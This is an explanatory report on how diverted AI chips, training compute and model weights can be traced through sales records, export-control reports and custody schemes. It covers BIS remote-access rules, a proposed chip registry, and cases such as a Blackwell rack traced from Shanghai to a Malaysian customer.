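# Tracing diverted AI chips, training compute and model weights through records and reports

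## What can be diverted, and what a record must show

AI chips are processors built to do the huge number of multiplications that modern artificial intelligence requires. To train a model, a developer connects thousands of these chips in a data centre and runs them for weeks or months, adjusting the model until it does its tasks well. The result is a file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with that file and some chips to run it on can use the model.

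Governments and developers try to keep AI chips, training compute and model weights from certain parties. The United States began restricting exports of high-performance AI chips to China in October 2022 (Del Sozzo et al., 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, is in charge of these restrictions. Some researchers want international agreements under which states would show one another what their large computing clusters are doing. Developers guard the weights of their best models because a rival who copied them would get the trained model without paying for a very expensive training run.

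Diversion is the movement, use or copying of AI chips, training compute or model weights beyond what their owner or a regulator authorised. Tracing a diversion means working out afterwards what happened, which depends a good deal on records made beforehand. The ideal is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an asset, where and when, from its making to its destruction. This is possible for a chip but poorly suited to compute and weights.

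### An object, a flow and a file

A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, and its maker can count it and give it a serial number. The difficulties, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), are that factories make millions of AI chips a year, that the chips are easy to carry, and that they are widely used for ordinary civilian work. They mostly travel inside servers, which are harder to move. GZERO Media describes machines that hold only a handful of chips but weigh several thousand pounds and are as large as a refrigerator.

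US law rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of additional export controls* (2023) calculates TPP from a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. It doubles that rate, because each step counts as two operations, and multiplies the result by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that manages 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is one of the levels at which control begins. TPP also adds up across chips. A US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which implies roughly 16,000 TPP per chip.

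Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. At its peak rate on 16-bit numbers, the 4,800-TPP chip does 3 × 10^14 FLOP in a second and about 2.6 × 10^19 in a day. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 such chips 39 days at that rate, and longer in practice because real workloads often fall short of the theoretical peak. A cluster has the same TPP whether it ran for a day or a year, because TPP measures how fast its chips can compute, not how many operations they have done.

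Chips look the same after a training run as before it, so an investigator who arrives afterwards has to estimate the compute used from the operator's logs, invoices, electricity readings and, if anyone can find it, the trained model. Even honest logs need careful reading, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares at 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A usable record has to make clear whether its figure includes repeated operations.

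A model's weights are stored as a file that is not very large by data centre standards. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a stocktake that would reveal a missing server would not reveal that a competitor had obtained a copy of the weights.

### Four forms of diversion

People can physically smuggle chips to places the export licence does not allow by shipping them under a false description or through a country with looser rules. On 15 October 2026, customs officers at Malaysia's main airport intercepted 30 servers with advanced AI chips declared as electric components. *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that officials believed a syndicate was using the country as a stopover on the way to another part of Asia.

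A change of use at an authorised site involves no movement of chips. A company buys chips lawfully, installs them where it said it would, passes its inspection, and later uses them for a purpose it never declared. A cluster bought for physics simulations, for example, might be used to train a language model. A US rule covers one version of this. BIS released it on 16 November 2026, and it was due to take effect on publication three days later. It applies to foreign data centres that give access to more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the operator needs authorisation even if the chips were already in place when it began to offer that access.

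Suppose a site has 1,000 H100 chips, all serving local firms. If the operator reassigns 800 of them to a customer with a Chinese parent, that customer can use about 12.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold. An inspector who rechecked the serial numbers would still find every chip in the same rack.

A barred user can rent chips remotely instead of owning them. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese tech workers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, carrying about 4.8 million gigabytes of training data in total. According to Tom's Hardware's retelling, *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, their company had rented 300 servers in a Malaysian data centre and built its model there without importing any chips.

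The same episode shows why investigators care about the end user, the party that finally uses a chip or its computing power, and not just the buyers and resellers along the way. A Malaysian data-centre company held the servers. A Singapore-registered subsidiary had signed the earlier rental agreement, and the Malaysian side later asked its client to register locally instead. The end user throughout was the Chinese company, whose name need not have appeared on the lease.

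Views on whether such a rental counts as diversion have changed. A BIS rule of October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not say whether this covered renting out computing time. In January 2026, Del Sozzo and colleagues still wrote that export controls did not stop unsanctioned users in a restricted country from reaching chips through offshore data centres. BIS now says the 2023 wording prohibited the practice all along, a move that the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some amusement. If that reading holds, many leases from 2024 and 2025 retroactively count as diversions, and the operators who signed them may have had little reason at the time to record who was behind the customer.

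Rental and change of use overlap, since an operator that takes on a barred tenant has also changed what its site is for. But they leave different traces. An investigator may be able to identify a barred tenant from a customer file, but needs a record of the work itself to learn that a lawful tenant has switched from simulating weather to training a model.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems where their owner keeps them. An outside intruder can do it, as can an employee with a valid password. The size of the weights is no great obstacle. By the Wall Street Journal's figures, each of those hard drives held 80 terabytes, enough for more than 500 copies of the 70-billion-weight model. In January 2025 BIS created an export control for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers do not publish them. The November 2026 rule removes that control, which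 leaves the owner's permission as the main difference between a proper copy and a stolen one.

### What a trace has to answer

An investigator who suspects a diversion needs to know which item was diverted, who last held it lawfully, when it left, and who has it now. For a chip, all four questions can be answered in principle. For training compute, the investigator can hope to learn which training run it was, who supplied the computing and when, but no one holds the operations once they have been performed. For weights, the original holder is obvious, but it may be impossible to list everyone who has them now.

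In one US prosecution that GZERO Media describes, smugglers allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers from chips, and dummy servers to fool American inspectors. Attestation is harder to remove than a label. It is a signed message that proves a chip's identity or state using a secret key built into the chip. A verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key on file for that serial number. The number changes each time, so an old reply can't be reused. The method depends on the key staying secret, and it identifies the chip, not the person giving it work.

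A training run has no serial number, so an investigator has to identify it by the chips it used, its dates, and the model it produced. An exact copy of a model's weights can be identified by its hash, a short number computed from the whole file. Changing even one of 70 billion weights changes the hash, so identifying a modified copy takes evidence about how the model behaves or how closely its weights resemble the original's.

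A custody record for chips identifies the last lawful holder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which the latest holder in the chain is responsible for a diverted chip, which gives every company in the chain a reason to vet the next one. This doesn't establish whether the holder sold the chip, lost it or was robbed. For rented computing, the equivalent holders are the data-centre operator and the customer in its books, and both may be lawful businesses fronting for somebody else. The owner of stolen weights still has them, so it is more useful to ask who had permission to read the file, which could be many people at a large developer.

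Investigators can usually narrow a chip's departure only to a range of dates. If an inspector verified the chip on 1 March and found an empty slot on 1 September, it left sometime in those six months, and shipping papers or attestation replies may narrow the range. In a training run nothing departs, so investigators need to establish when the computing happened. Logs can date it closely, and even without them, the run cannot have started before the chips arrived. Only access and network logs can show the hour when someone copied model weights. Without those logs, the theft can be dated only to between the day that version of the model was finished and the day the copy surfaced.

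A diverted chip has only one current location, though it may be hard to find, whereas a stolen weights file can be copied and may have one holder or many. Recovering one copy does not account for any others.

### Records made beforehand, evidence found afterwards

A measure can be good at preventing diversion but useless for tracing it. Licences and locked server cages are meant to prevent diversion. An inspection that finds fewer chips than the books list detects a discrepancy, but does not show where the missing chips went. In the Malaysian seizure, an inspection caught 30 servers even though Malaysia had required permits for exporting or trans-shipping US-origin AI chips since 2025. The airport's customs director declined to give details of the chips' origin or final destination while the investigation continued, so the trace remained incomplete, at least publicly.

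Random audits, too, are mainly useful for detecting diversion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reasonably argues that inspectors need not check every chip, because a frontier training run uses so many that a sample would probably reveal signs of diversion. If an audit finds 200 chips missing, investigators still have to find out where they went.

Tracing a diversion requires matching two kinds of evidence. The first is a record made in the ordinary course of business, before anyone knew which entries would matter, such as a sales ledger, a workload log, a stored hash, or the report that some laws require once a training run passes a set amount of compute. The second is evidence that turns up later, such as a seized server or a whistleblower's account. After a server rack was reportedly found in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte matched serial numbers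 in Chinese documents to its own shipments, which provided a lead to a Malaysian customer, The Straits Times reported in *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

Advance records can be false from the start, as with a customs declaration for "electric components". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that custody systems risk becoming symbolic without routine, credible verification, and proposes audits by certified third parties along with surprise inspections.

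Tracing computation depends more on records made beforehand than tracing chips does, because computation leaves no object with a serial number to find later. One proposed use of such records is to show that a developer has not trained a model above some limit. In the version set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the developer produces verified receipts for all the work its data centres did, shows that none of it belonged to such a run, and shows that the total matches what the chips could have done. This method, called compute accounting, works only if the receipts are made at the time, because nobody can reconstruct them from an idle machine two years later.

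A compute record also works only for chips that the verifier knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for known data centres from making sure that nobody has hidden ones. Even perfect logs from every declared cluster would not reveal a smuggled cluster elsewhere, so any chips missing from the chip record will be missing from the compute record too. The paper suggests whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence to help fill such gaps. These need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear. Many of the technical alternatives, such as chips that securely log their own activity and devices that tap the traffic between chips, do not yet exist in a rigorously tested form.

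The owner of model weights also has to prepare before a theft. A log of who read the file has to be running when the theft happens, and the owner cannot add an identifying mark to a copy that has already been stolen. The owner can compare a stolen copy with the original at any time, if it has access to the copy.

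## Records of chip sales, transfers and rentals

A chip's paper trail is best in the factory and gets worse with almost every hand-over. For example, an Nvidia H100 bound for a rented cluster in Malaysia starts at a foundry, which etches its circuits onto a silicon wafer. A packaging plant joins the cut-out silicon to its memory, and an assembler mounts the package on a board. A server maker installs eight of these boards in one machine, a distributor sells the machine to a data centre, and the data centre's operator rents out time on it. These companies number things for their own purposes, such as tracking defects, honouring warranties and sending bills, and investigators have to make do with those numbers.

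| Stage | Usual identifier | Who records it and who can see it | How the link to the next stage breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Lot number, wafer number, position on the wafer | The foundry, which shares it with the chip's designer | Cutting up the wafer separates the chip from the wafer's number |
| Packaging | Code printed on the package, often an identity number stored in the chip | The packaging plant and the designer | A printed code may cover a whole batch |
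| Board | Serial number, on a label and readable by software | The assembler and the chip company | A repair shop replaces the board |
| Server | Serial number of the machine, list of the boards inside | The server maker | The owner swaps boards between machines |
| Distributor | Invoice, packing list, product code | The distributor and its customer, with customs seeing part of it | The papers give a quantity and no serial numbers |
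| Data centre | Asset tag, rack position, board numbers | The operator | The inventory does not show who uses the machine |
| Renter | Account, contract, usage log | The operator or a cloud reseller | The account holder works for somebody else |

An investigator who seizes the server can start from its serial number and the numbers that software reads from its boards. The server maker can look up which boards it installed in that server and which distributor bought it, and the distributor should know which data centre it went to. If the boards don't match the server maker's list, somebody has swapped them, and the chip company has to look up where the unexpected boards went. Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack from serial numbers to a Malaysian customer. These traces are slow because the companies are in different countries and usually have records only of their own purchases and sales.

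The worst gap in the records comes at the last step, rental, because the numbers recorded at earlier steps all identify hardware, while a renter has only an account. Scheduling software can log which boards served which account and when, but if the operator doesn't keep that log, even a complete list of serial numbers won't show who used the chips.

### Checks at the foundry

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know where the finished chips will end up. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out extra checks for foundries and for the outside firms that package and test chips. A foundry must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it can establish otherwise. BIS (2026) summarised the ways to do so in an April notice. They involve a designer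 or packaging firm that BIS has approved, or a designer that meets the criteria to count as "authorised". Companies must apply to join the approved lists. The 2025 rule also introduced reporting on newer customers.

BIS tightened these checks in November 2026. Previously, some foundries and packaging firms could overcome the presumption by attesting to the characteristics of the finished chip. They can no longer do this if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country group that BIS treats as higher risk, or in one of five newly controlled countries. In those cases, the designer generally has to be approved or authorised, according to the National Law Review. The change also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved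 them.

These checks require the foundry to find out whose design it is manufacturing and who owns the designer, which can expose a Chinese company that orders its own chips through a front company abroad. They do little against diversion of the H100, because its designer is well known and the diversion happens after the foundry has delivered the chips.

### Five countries and a monthly report

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials, according to A&O Shearman's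 *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but BIS's summary of the rule lists only the other five countries.

No licence is necessary under this part of the rule if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The duty is in section 743.10 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rulebook that BIS enforces. Each report is due by the first business day of the following month, so suppliers had to file the first ones by 1 December. The National Law Review lists what a report must contain:

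- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the chip's export-control classification
- the product name and SKU, which is the seller's code for a type of product
- the TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction.

That list doesn't include serial numbers. Suppose a supplier reports 40 servers delivered to an American company's data centre in Johor on 25 November, and five servers of the same model are found in another country the following spring. BIS can't tell from the report whether the five came from those 40 or from a batch that another supplier sold elsewhere. The report still narrows the search, because BIS can identify everyone who reported that SKU and ask each of them for the serial numbers in its shipping files. If a supplier recorded only the quantity, BIS can't take the trace any further.

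An older section of the EAR, 743.2, is a precedent for reporting on individual customers after delivery. The version on BIS's website in April 2026 requires exporters of certain high-performance computers to file post-shipment reports for specified destinations. The monthly reports on AI chips cover only part of the trade. A sale to a Malaysian-owned company requires a licence, so it leaves an application on file instead of a monthly report. A sale to a data centre in Japan that has no Chinese customers requires neither a licence nor a monthly report under the new rule.

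### Data centres that serve restricted companies

An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can still rent its chips to a Chinese company. The new section 744.24 of the EAR applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it has no exception for those run by American companies. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Being aware of a high probability of this counts as knowing. A covered company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

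At the National Law Review's more exact figure of 15,832 TPP per H100, 95 eight-chip servers exceed the threshold. So do 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or five 72-chip GB200 racks (four come to about 10.4 million TPP). The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 95 H100 servers at roughly 10 kilowatts each need about one megawatt before cooling. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and these figures support that view.

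TPP does not account for how long a chip is used, so estimating training compute from a rental record requires the start and end dates as well as the number of chips.

BIS applies a second test under an older provision, section 744.23, which bars unlicensed exports of advanced chips "for an entity" that is a covered company. According to BIS, this includes cases where such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two tests cover different rentals. At a site with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese tenant with 600 of them has access to about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but its 60% share meets the older test. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a tenant with 900 has only 9% of the capacity, but its roughly 14.2 million TPP exceeds the new threshold. An operator therefore has to record both the amount of computing power a tenant can use and its share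 of the site to know whether either test applies.

#### Linked data centres

An operator might try to stay under the threshold of 12 million TPP by dividing a customer's work between buildings. For example, 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another are each below the threshold but exceed it together. BIS adds them up if the sites are "linked data centres", and a digital link is enough to qualify. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

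The same law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest. That may be a sensible way to comply, but whether the rule applies would then depend on network settings that an engineer can change in an afternoon. Serial numbers and floor plans won't show whether two sites were linked on a given date, so an investigator would need old network configurations and the scheduler's logs of where each job ran.

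#### Customer checks

Section 744.24 makes suppliers collect records about their buyers' customers. In a note to the rule, BIS tells exporters to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and to be able to hand it over. The checks must establish whether people or companies in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. The National Law Review reports that BIS included control as well as ownership partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

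If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask for the information. The supplier, the data centre and, on request, BIS will also then hold copies of the same customer file, which makes it harder for one of them to rewrite it later.

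The inquiry can extend to customers of customers. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the control covers a data centre whose tenant comes from an unrestricted country but trains AI models for a covered company, or provides models to one. A Singaporean consultancy with no Chinese shareholders could fall under this control if it rented 900 H100s and trained a model for a client in Beijing. An ownership check would not reveal the problem, so the operator would have to learn about the consultancy's contracts, and the operator's own supplier would have to rely on the operator having asked.

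For authorised sales to China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relies on the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The buyer has the most to gain from keeping those customers' business, so the value of its records depends on someone else checking them.

BIS treats a change in the use of chips already in place as a transfer within the country, so whoever possesses the chips must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A supplier that ships without a licence must, in specified circumstances, warn the recipient of this duty, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). An investigator who finds a signed copy of the warning in the operator's files can show that the operator knew of the duty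 before it took on the tenant.

Operators that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their applications should give BIS a useful but incomplete list of such rentals, since applicants have to identify themselves.

No licence is needed if someone files a report with BIS and the computing is used only in a commercial recommender system, the kind of software that picks products for an online shop or posts for a social network. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. An operator could file honestly for a recommender and later run something else on the same chips, so checking the filing would require comparing it with workload logs. Section 744.24 also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported, according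 to the National Law Review. A Chinese company that rents computing time in Virginia therefore leaves no record under this rule, though the American operator presumably still has account and billing records.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

For years BIS told cloud companies that it did not regulate the rental of computing power. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), dates this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user.

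BIS now presents its new control as a logical extension of existing ones. It argues that US law lets it restrict where chips go and what their holders use them for, and that giving a covered company access to them is a use. Under the EAR, an in-country transfer includes a change of end use, so on this view a chip can be "transferred" without being moved.

WilmerHale doubt that this settles the matter, because BIS itself had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers from Congress to control remote access. The bill has not become law, which counts against BIS's legal position. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed that it be issued, which WilmerHale take as a sign of disagreement within the government. That announcement is evidence about the politics of the rule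 more than its legality.

The weakest part is probably the duty on operators that already have their chips. BIS routinely restricts exports, including shipments by a supplier that knows what the buyer will do with the hardware. But when an operator continues a lease, nothing is exported and the end use may not have changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specify which prohibition a licence for these operators would lift. If a court struck down only this duty, suppliers would still have to collect customer information on new sales, but leases on chips already installed could again go untracked.

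BIS maintains that its 2023 wording already covered old leases in which a tenant used more than half a site, and it advises companies that violated this to disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about past deployments as contestable. Disclosure would give investigators the rental history they lack, but many operators will wait because coming forward would also mean conceding a legal point they might have won.

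BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 licence duty applies to subsidiaries of covered companies even when they operate elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A sales file that gives only a Singapore office and tax number is therefore inadequate. The seller also needs to record the buyer's ultimate parent and the date of that information, because ownership changes.

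### How long the records last

Exporters have to keep transaction records for five years. PolicyRisk's *Defense Exporters Must Report Secret Offset Deals* lists a 2026 notice in which BIS put this requirement forward for official review. A chip can stay in use for longer than five years. Nvidia launched its A100 in 2020, and a seller that delivered a server full of them that November, and had no later dealings over it, could have destroyed the records in November 2025. The server may well still be running. It may also have passed to its second or third owner by then, which is when an investigator would most want to see the records of the original sale.

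A retention period that starts at the sale suits inquiries into a single transaction. For tracing a chip's custody, it would make more sense to keep the record until a few years after somebody has verified that the chip no longer works. The extra storage would cost very little. Companies might object to keeping evidence that could be used against them, but that is a poor reason for a regulator to let them destroy it.

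### What Malaysia records

US suppliers can only report what they know, so a second place to look for records is the country where the chips arrive. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If the import disclosures included each supplier's name, officials could compare them with the monthly US reports to check whether the chips a supplier reported delivering had arrived in Malaysia. The power figures would roughly indicate whether the machines were running, but neither set of figures would identify the tenants.

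Malaysia's 2025 permit rule covers the export and trans-shipment of US-origin AI chips, according to the Associated Press. By that description, it does not cover a sale between two Malaysian companies or a lease to a foreign customer who logs in over the internet. A buyer in Johor could therefore resell servers to another local company without a permit, and the servers would reappear in Malaysian records only if someone declared them honestly at the border. American law does cover transfers within Malaysia, but Malaysian customs officers don't enforce American law.

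The US government wants to close such gaps by pressing other governments as well as companies. BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and mentions import restrictions and further licence requirements as possible responses. This might persuade a government to collect better records, but it might also encourage officials to keep quiet about diversions they discover.

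### Ordinary business that breaks the record

Resale is the simplest way to lose track of a chip. For example, a liquidator might auction 60 servers from a bankrupt data centre to a dealer, who splits them among four buyers. The chip company's records still list the bankrupt data centre as the owner. The liquidator has a list of lots, and the dealer has four invoices, which may give serial numbers or just say "used servers, 15 units". These gaps can arise without any dishonesty, but a smuggler can exploit them because an invoice lost after a legitimate auction is hard to distinguish from one thrown away to hide a sale.

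Repairs can make records of serial numbers inaccurate. When a board fails, the owner returns it and receives one with a different serial number, so the server maker's original parts list is wrong unless someone corrects it. A workshop may repair the faulty board and resell it, or remove its processor and solder it to a new board. If the processor is moved, the new board's serial number leads to the wrong history, which can be corrected only with an identity number stored in the processor. An owner who wanted to divert a working board could report it as faulty and return a dead one bought second-hand, so repair centres need to check that the serial number on the board they receive matches the one the customer reported.

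When chips are scrapped, the owner gets a certificate, typically from the recycling company it paid. The certificate may state that 500 boards were shredded. If the recycler did not record the serial numbers first, nobody can later prove which boards they were. The certificate would also look the same if the recycler had removed the 50 best boards to sell. A credible record needs a witness, or at least a scan of each chip's identity number just before the chip is destroyed.

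When a shell company is involved, hardware records can be free of errors and still mislead. In the earlier case of the four engineers in Malaysia, the first tenant was a Singapore subsidiary and the next was a local company, both acting for the same Chinese user. A shell can give its true address, pay its bills and produce real registration papers. The signs that it is a shell tend to be outside the sales file, such as a director who runs 30 other companies or a deposit from an unrelated account. Suppliers that check ownership only at the sale will miss a change of shareholders the following week.

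Sub-letting can hide the end user from the operator's rental records, just as resale can hide the final buyer from the original seller's records. For example, an operator might lease 800 chips to a cloud reseller, which divides them among 20 customers, one of which supplies a training service to a company in China. The operator's log shows one tenant, the reseller's log shows 20 accounts, and only the training company has a contract that names the end user. BIS reads "for an entity" broadly enough to make this whole chain relevant, but that does not make the records available. The practical remedy is a lease clause requiring each reseller to collect its customers' identities and provide them on request, though the operator then has to enforce it against companies whose business it wants.

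### A registry of every chip

Most of these records cover a single transaction and don't show what happens to the chip afterwards. A registry would have one entry per chip, updated at every change of holder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes custody records, certified auditors and surprise inspections, which would be a step toward such a registry. The scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which makes the latest holder responsible for a diverted chip, would be another.

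A chip's record would have to begin at packaging, when the chip first has its own identity, and would include the number stored in the chip, its model and its total processing performance (TPP). The board assembler would add the board's serial number, and the server maker would add the server's. Each later entry would name the chip's legal holder, the holder's ultimate parent and the site, with dates. Customers who rent the chip are better recorded in a separate file, since they may change by the hour, but the registry could identify the operator that holds that file.

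If only the seller reports a resale, a dishonest seller can invent a buyer. Requiring the buyer to read the numbers from the machines and confirm receipt would mean that the two had to collude to fake a sale. Until the buyer confirmed, the registry would show the transfer as not accepted and the seller would remain responsible for the chips, which would give it a good reason to chase the confirmation. A repair centre would report the old and new numbers together, and a recycler would close the entry after a witnessed scan. An owner that lost chips to theft or fire would have to report the loss within a set number of days instead of at the next audit.

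The cost of a chip registry is mainly labour. If the industry ships five million AI chips a year and each goes through six reportable steps, the registry gains 30 million entries a year. At one kilobyte each, they take up 30 gigabytes, about a fifth of the space needed to store a model with 70 billion weights. If the chips are in 625,000 eight-chip servers, each server changes hands four times, and scanning and confirming takes five minutes per hand-over, the work takes about 208,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs $10.4 million, or about $2 per chip. These inputs are invented and the true figure could be ten times as high, but that would still add little to the price of a server. The total leaves out the cost of inspectors, without whom the registry would be of little use.

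Chips sold before the registry existed are harder to account for. Makers could upload any surviving sales files to show the first known buyer of each serial number. Current owners would then have a set period to claim their chips by reading the serial numbers from the hardware, with a promise that a late or missing invoice would not in itself lead to a penalty. Makers could also require registration for warranties and support. Some serial numbers would still be unclaimed when the period ended. Many of these would belong to scrapped machines or to small companies that never heard of the deadline, so an unclaimed number would be a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling.

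#### Objections

Companies would worry about trade secrets. A list of who received how many chips, and when, would let a rival estimate when a developer planned its next big training run, and it might reveal a server maker's customers. One reply is that BIS already receives much of this in the monthly reports, and that serial numbers add little a competitor could use. Access could also be limited to investigators who have a particular chip and want its history. This is a fair answer for a registry run by a single government, but the staff of an international registry might come from countries that the chips' owners are trying to keep this information from.

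Storing hashes instead of the serial numbers offers poor protection. A 13-digit number has 10^13 possible values, and a computer that tests 10 billion hashes a second can try them all in under 17 minutes. To prevent this, the registry would have to mix a secret value into each hash, and someone would have to keep that value secure.

The burden on small companies is a more practical objection. A global manufacturer can connect its warehouse software to a registry, but a dealer who sells ten used servers a year would have to relearn the system for each sale. Limiting the duty to chips designed or marketed for data centres would spare people who sell gaming cards and ordinary computers, and a dealer could upload one scan per server. But exempting small dealers altogether would defeat the registry's purpose, because records are thinnest in the second-hand trade.

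Foreign jurisdiction is the most serious difficulty. The United States claims authority over the hardware abroad. The National Law Review explains that, under the worldwide rule BIS kept in November 2026, a controlled foreign-made chip subject to the EAR remains so after a company builds it into a foreign-made server. Washington could therefore make registration a condition of sale and require each buyer to impose the same condition on the next. A large data centre that wants next year's chips would probably comply. A dealer who buys used servers for cash and needs nothing more from Nvidia has much less reason to, and the authorities in his country may have no legal power, or no wish, to inspect his records. A registry run by several governments could give local officials that power, but the governments would have to negotiate which of them may see the entries.

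## Cases in which diverted servers were traced

Without a registry, tracing a diverted server means finding an identifying number and persuading the company that issued it to look it up. Much of what is known about the cases below comes from press reports or from charges that no court has tested. The main exception is the guilty plea of a broker in the Super Micro case.

### A rack of 72 Blackwell chips

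In November 2026, reporters found a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Shanghai through paperwork for a bank loan. A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered the rack as collateral for 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank, and the filings included a serial number. Lenders have reason to want that number because it identifies the machine they can seize if the borrower doesn't pay.

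*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times, describes how the reporters then typed the serial number into a public warranty database. They learned that Gigabyte had made the product and that its model name matched a GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Shipping one to China requires a US licence, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that the racks were too big to smuggle.

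The database identified the rack's maker but not its buyer. Bloomberg sent Gigabyte the serial number and asked who had bought the rack and when, but Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. Bloomberg published its story on 27 November. On 30 November, with Gigabyte's shares down nearly 6% that morning, a spokesman said the company had matched the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The lookup was therefore probably not very hard, and Gigabyte had little reason to share the answer until the story came out.

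Public reports trace the equipment's route only as far as Malaysia. Gigabyte didn't name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. According to The Straits Times, Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and it said it would halt shipments to this customer if it found a breach. It also believed it had sent the same customer more small shipments after the rack. Neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted the company by the time of the report.

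The two records show only that the serial number is genuine and that Gigabyte sent the rack with that number to Malaysia. The borrower could have put the number of someone else's machine on the loan application. This seems unlikely, because the bank accepted the collateral and other borrowers have pledged restricted hardware at the same data centre. Ruling it out would require someone to read the number off the rack in Shanghai.

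That data centre, the Yangtze River Delta Project, also has machines that are harder to trace. A second company there, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with Blackwell chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also disclosed 32 servers with Nvidia's older H200 chips. Their model names had a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents gave no serial numbers, so nobody can ask Gigabyte who bought those servers.

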